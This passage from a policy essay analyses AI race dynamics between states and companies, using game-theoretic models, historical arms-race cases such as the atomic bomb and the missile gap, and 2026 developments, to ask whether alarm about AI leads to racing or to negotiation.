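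Suppose that each state is 70 per cent confident that the other will wait. Waiting has an expected payoff of 7 and racing 6.5, so both wait and each gets 10. Then advisers persuade both governments that no treaty will ever hold, and confidence falls to 50 per cent. The expected payoff is now 5 for waiting and 5.5 for racing, so both race and each gets 3, even though neither state has become more aggressive and AI is no more dangerous. Each state also sees the other racing, which seems to confirm the advisers' warning and makes it harder to restore confidence.

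The feedback can also work in the other direction. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) call this kind of game a trust dilemma, in which each state would rather wait if the other waits but race if the other races. They argue that inspections could create some initial trust, which would grow as each state saw the other keep the agreement. The inspections would not have to be perfect. In their example, each state gets 10 if both wait and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should wait if it is more than about 11 per cent confident that the other will.

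They also give a much less hopeful example. In it, the United States believes it has a 90 per cent chance of controlling a superintelligence if it builds one, and that if it holds back, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build one, which it considers as bad as losing control of its own. A government that cares only about national survival will then build the superintelligence, despite the 10 per cent risk to humanity. It would hold back only if it were at least 90 per cent sure that China would too.

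The two examples give such different thresholds because racing has a different value in each. In the first, a state that races alone gets a fifth of what it would get from mutual restraint, while in the second it has a 90 per cent chance of a good result. Nobody can measure these values, so the level of confidence that real governments need could be almost anywhere between low and high.

If racing alone were worth 12 instead of 8, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma, and each state would do better by racing whatever it expected the other to do, so pessimism would make no difference. The feedback argument therefore applies only to actors who would prefer mutual restraint to winning. Katzke and Futerman think states should have this preference, because a race could cause a war, lead to a loss of control, or give a few people in the winning country enough power to end its democracy. AI companies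 may be closer to a prisoner's dilemma, as Axios suggested, because the winner could earn enormous profits. In that case, a law that makes racing less profitable would help more than reassurance.

### Cutting corners when the race is close

News that rivals are close behind can make a race that has already begun more dangerous. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which teams can get ahead by being less careful. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of *c* − *s* builds the first AI, which causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. When *μ* is large, capability affects who wins more than risk-taking does.

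The teams also differ from ordinary competitors in how much they mind losing, which is measured by their enmity, *e*. When *e* is 0, a team does not care who succeeds, and when *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose first that the *n* teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. Each one reduces its safety until the benefit of a better chance of winning no longer outweighs the extra risk of disaster. The chance of disaster is then

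1 − μ / (en)

or zero if *μ* is at least as large as *en*. More teams and more enmity both increase the danger.

If every team knows every other team's capability, the leader considers only its lead over the second team. With a lead of *Δ* and enmity of *e*, it chooses a safety level of *Δ*/*e*, or complete safety if its lead is large enough. At that level, the second team would gain nothing by taking more risks to overtake it. With full enmity (*e* = 1) and a lead of 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, which leaves a 70 per cent chance of disaster.

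The formulas give these chances of disaster when *μ* is 2:

| Teams | Enmity | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous, except when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

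In this model, ignorance is always safest, and with full enmity the danger is greatest when everyone can see how close the others are. If the leader believes a warning that five rivals will catch up within two years, it will think it has many competitors and a small lead, which gives it a reason to take fewer precautions.

However, the teams in the model can't agree to stop, and they learn only about capability. A treaty depends on states knowing whether their rivals are complying, and that kind of information can build trust. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can get in the way of an agreement. Companies now advertise their models' test scores, so rivals can hardly avoid learning about each other's capabilities.

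Developers who are behind feel the pressure too. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game that lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each further round. Players could advance faster by taking more risk, and those who fell behind developed less safely. But they risked only their own results, so the experiment is weak evidence of how people would behave if a mistake could kill everyone.

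### Races against rivals who were not racing

Governments have rushed to build weapons because they misjudged a rival. Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl describe two cases in *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022).

The first example is the atomic bomb. Many of the scientists who urged the United States to build one, including Albert Einstein and Leo Szilard, feared that Germany would do so first. But in June 1942, Hitler decided against a major effort. His advisers expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and Germany needed the workers and materials for other weapons. The Americans did not know this, and in 1944 their project took 0.4 per cent of the country's economic output.

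By the end of 1944, it was clear that Germany had abandoned its bomb project. Joseph Rotblat, who had helped start the British project, left Los Alamos, the American bomb laboratory, for that reason, but almost no one else did. Once thousands of people were working on the bomb, evidence that there was no race did not stop them.

The second case is the "missile gap". In the late 1950s, American experts believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles and might soon be able to destroy most American bombers on the ground. Khrushchev encouraged the mistake by boasting that his factories turned out missiles "like sausages". The United States hurried to build its own. In 1961, American intelligence concluded that the Soviet Union had four intercontinental missiles, while the United States had about forty. The US Army and Navy had doubted the gap, but their objections had little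 influence, and the government kept the corrected figures secret for years.

Similar mistakes may happen with AI. Belfield and Ruhl cite the AI expert Missy Cummings, who points out that AI advances are easy to fake. A country could therefore race to match an ability its rival does not have.

These cases are good evidence that a mistaken belief can start a race, but weaker evidence that the rivals then make each other speed up. Germany did not speed up in response to the American project. The Soviet Union benefited instead, by stealing the project's secrets and testing a bomb in 1949. The Soviet Union took several years to answer the American missile programme with its own large build-up.

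Belfield and Ruhl concede that some sprints are justified, and that the scientists were right to press for a bomb in 1942, given what they knew. Governments have also made the opposite mistake of underestimating a rival's speed. American officials thought the Soviet Union would need about a decade to build a bomb, but it took only four years after the first American test.

Biological weapons offer a closer parallel to pessimism about treaties. President Nixon ended the American programme in 1969, and three years later the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention. But Soviet leaders assumed that the United States would cheat, and partly for that reason they broke the treaty, secretly building the largest biological weapons programme in history. Because the convention has no inspections, it gave them no way to find out that they were wrong.

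### Whether China is racing

People have worried since at least 2018 that talk of an AI race could do harm. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) distinguishes the risks of a real race from the risks of describing AI development as one. Either could lead developers to neglect safety or make conflict more likely.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, went further in a later essay, *The most dangerous fiction*, concluding that the story of China racing to superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) quote this in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* and largely agree. They see no secrecy like that of the nuclear arms race, and no clear public signs that China is trying to reach superintelligence first. They add that the United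 States does not consistently act as if it were in a race either, since it has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip sales to China.

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that China's main AI plan, the AI+ Initiative, focuses on using the technology throughout the economy and does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The five-year plan published in March 2026 says only that the country will explore ways to develop general AI. It also reports that the government has made no concerted effort to pool the country's compute, which a national project to build AGI would probably need.

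The article also describes how American companies have used the idea of a race. In 2017, Altman told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In January 2025, Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that America had to win the "AI war". Opponents of California's first attempt at an AI safety law warned that the law would let China take the lead.

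There is some reason to think China may be interested in a race. The article's author has written a paper with Ó hÉigeartaigh, so the two are not independent sources. The heads of several Chinese companies say they want to build AGI. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reports that Alibaba's chief executive has announced a plan to reach superintelligence, backed by more than $53 billion of investment. Public plans would also not reveal a secret project. A Chinese government race to superintelligence looks unlikely on this evidence, but it cannot be ruled out.

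Rendall and colleagues think that China could still start racing if people come to believe it already is. There is a little evidence for this. The White House said in the first line of its July 2025 AI plan that the United States was in a race for global dominance. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant at a meeting in Shanghai said this made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety measures. American talk of a race may weaken the Chinese officials and researchers whose support would matter most to an agreement.

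### When the race is real

However, even Bauschard, who criticizes talk of a race, accepts that a real race does not stop because one side denies it. If China will race whatever the United States does, the United States gets a payoff of 3 by racing and 0 by waiting. Companies are certainly competing, since five of them matched OpenAI's o1 within a year.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a change of language would be enough. But it does not justify assuming the worst, which can also be a harmful mistake. In the two-state game, a state that waits while its rival races loses 3 compared with racing. A state that races when its rival would have waited loses 2 if the rival goes on waiting, and 7 if the rival reacts by racing as well. The harm from racing by mistake therefore depends mainly on whether the rival reacts.

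A state can also limit what it loses by trusting its rival too much if it pauses only briefly, watches for new data centres and keeps its own programme ready to restart. These precautions make waiting alone less disastrous, so the state can wait with less confidence that its rival will too. If they raised the value of waiting alone from 0 to 2, the confidence required in the game would fall from 60 to about 33 per cent.

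Belief in a short window can also give a country a reason to attack. Bauschard warns that China could see an overwhelming American lead as a closing window, which would strengthen the motive Aschenbrenner acknowledged for a first strike.

### When alarm leads to talks

Alarm can also make governments cooperate. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war. President Kennedy later put the odds at between one in three and even. Within ten months, the two governments agreed on a hotline and signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty.

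Both agreements had been proposed before the crisis, and the crisis was probably not the only reason leaders became willing to accept them.

Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that rapid progress on global AI governance may become politically possible only in a crisis, when the harm from doing nothing is too great to ignore. Resolution 1373, the quickest measure in the historical record, needed a crisis. If Chatham House is right, warnings of a short window could help by making governments feel the urgency of a crisis before one happens.

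Waiting for an actual crisis would be a poor plan for people who expect the first misaligned superintelligence to kill everyone. They have to hope that a smaller disaster frightens governments while there is still time to act, and that governments respond by negotiating.

### Fear of a rival and fear of the technology

During the missile gap, American leaders feared that the Soviet Union was ahead and built missiles as fast as they could. Only a few years later, in the Cuban missile crisis, the same two governments had the same kinds of weapons, but this time the leaders of both countries feared a war that would destroy them both, and they negotiated.

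The difference changes the payoffs in the two-state game. If both governments became much more afraid of what a victorious rival would do, the value of waiting alone would fall from 0 to −10. If they instead became more afraid of misaligned AI, racing alone would be worth only 4, and a race between them only 1.

| What changes | Confidence a state needs in order to wait |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% |
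| Both fear a rival's victory more | 87% |
| Both fear misaligned AI more | 14% |

A state that is 50 per cent confident in its rival will race in the first two cases and wait in the third. Alarm about AI can therefore lead to racing or waiting, depending on what people fear.

A government that accepted Yudkowsky's first premise, that anyone who builds misaligned superintelligence kills everyone, would gain nothing by racing unless it thought its own AI would be safe. People who want to race because the danger is so great usually think their own AI would be safe, or at least that they would be more careful than their rivals. Aschenbrenner, for instance, wanted an American lead partly to leave time for safety work. He also started a hedge fund. According to Transformer, it manages over $1.5 billion and invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres, all of which a race would need.

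Roussel and colleagues reach a similar result with a more detailed model. Two states each choose to race, with a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, or to pause and make safety as high as possible. If the states fear losing control enough, each is better off pausing even if the other races. Within a range of lower fear, both would prefer a joint pause but need to trust each other to achieve it. If the fear is lower still, or the two are nearly level, they race. The leader might also pause while the follower races to overtake it.

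In the same model, states are more likely to race when they are confident that superintelligence can be built. Uncertainty makes a pause more attractive, because neither side can be sure that racing would win it anything. People who warn about AI can therefore work against themselves, because they often say both that superintelligence would be catastrophic, which encourages restraint, and that it is near, which may encourage racing. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026) finds the same conflict in a single message. In its model, a company discovers a danger and warns others, and outside defenders respond by protecting themselves, but a rival may take the warning as a sign of progress and rush its own research.

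Fear of the technology can also become so strong that it no longer restrains anyone. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) describes a "nothing left to lose" effect in one version of its model. Companies already facing a severe risk of disaster have little future to protect, so a bit more risk matters little to them. People who are sure that humanity will die anyway may accept a desperate plan for the same reason. The paper also finds that when companies doubt that their rivals are rational, they may race to ruin in every equilibrium, meaning every stable combination of choices. For restraint to hold, each company has to understand the danger and believe that its rivals understand it too.

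Alarm is therefore most likely to lead to talks when both sides fear the same disaster and each can see that the other does. A ready proposal also helps, such as the one the negotiators had in 1963. Alarm is most likely to lead to racing when each side mainly fears the other's success, believes it could control the technology itself, and cannot check what its rival is doing.

### The signs from 2026

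Both kinds of alarm appeared in 2026. In the spring, Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any country other than the United States set the global standard. By November, he was describing how the United States and China might share methods for testing models. Rendall and colleagues quote Trump as declaring "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" He agreed with Xi to open a channel for AI incidents but also tightened the chip controls.

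The companies changed their behaviour a little more. Anthropic delayed training and OpenAI promised to admit evaluators after the summer's AI incidents, when people feared a specific failure as well as a competitor. That fits the idea that fear of the technology encourages restraint, but it is weak evidence because the steps were small and the companies had other reasons to take them, such as avoiding stricter laws.

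It is even harder to tell whether belief in a short window has sped up AI. Progress accelerated in 2026, but mainly because AI was doing more of the research. Companies would also have had commercial reasons to hurry without any talk of a window. The year's events are consistent with pessimism and racing reinforcing each other, but they don't show how strong the effect is.

Forecasters cannot avoid the problem by keeping quiet, since governments have little reason to begin negotiating if they do not know time is short. But forecasters can influence how people use their forecasts. The AI Futures Project used its shortened timelines to argue for a pause, while Aschenbrenner used a similarly short timeline in 2024 to argue that America should race.
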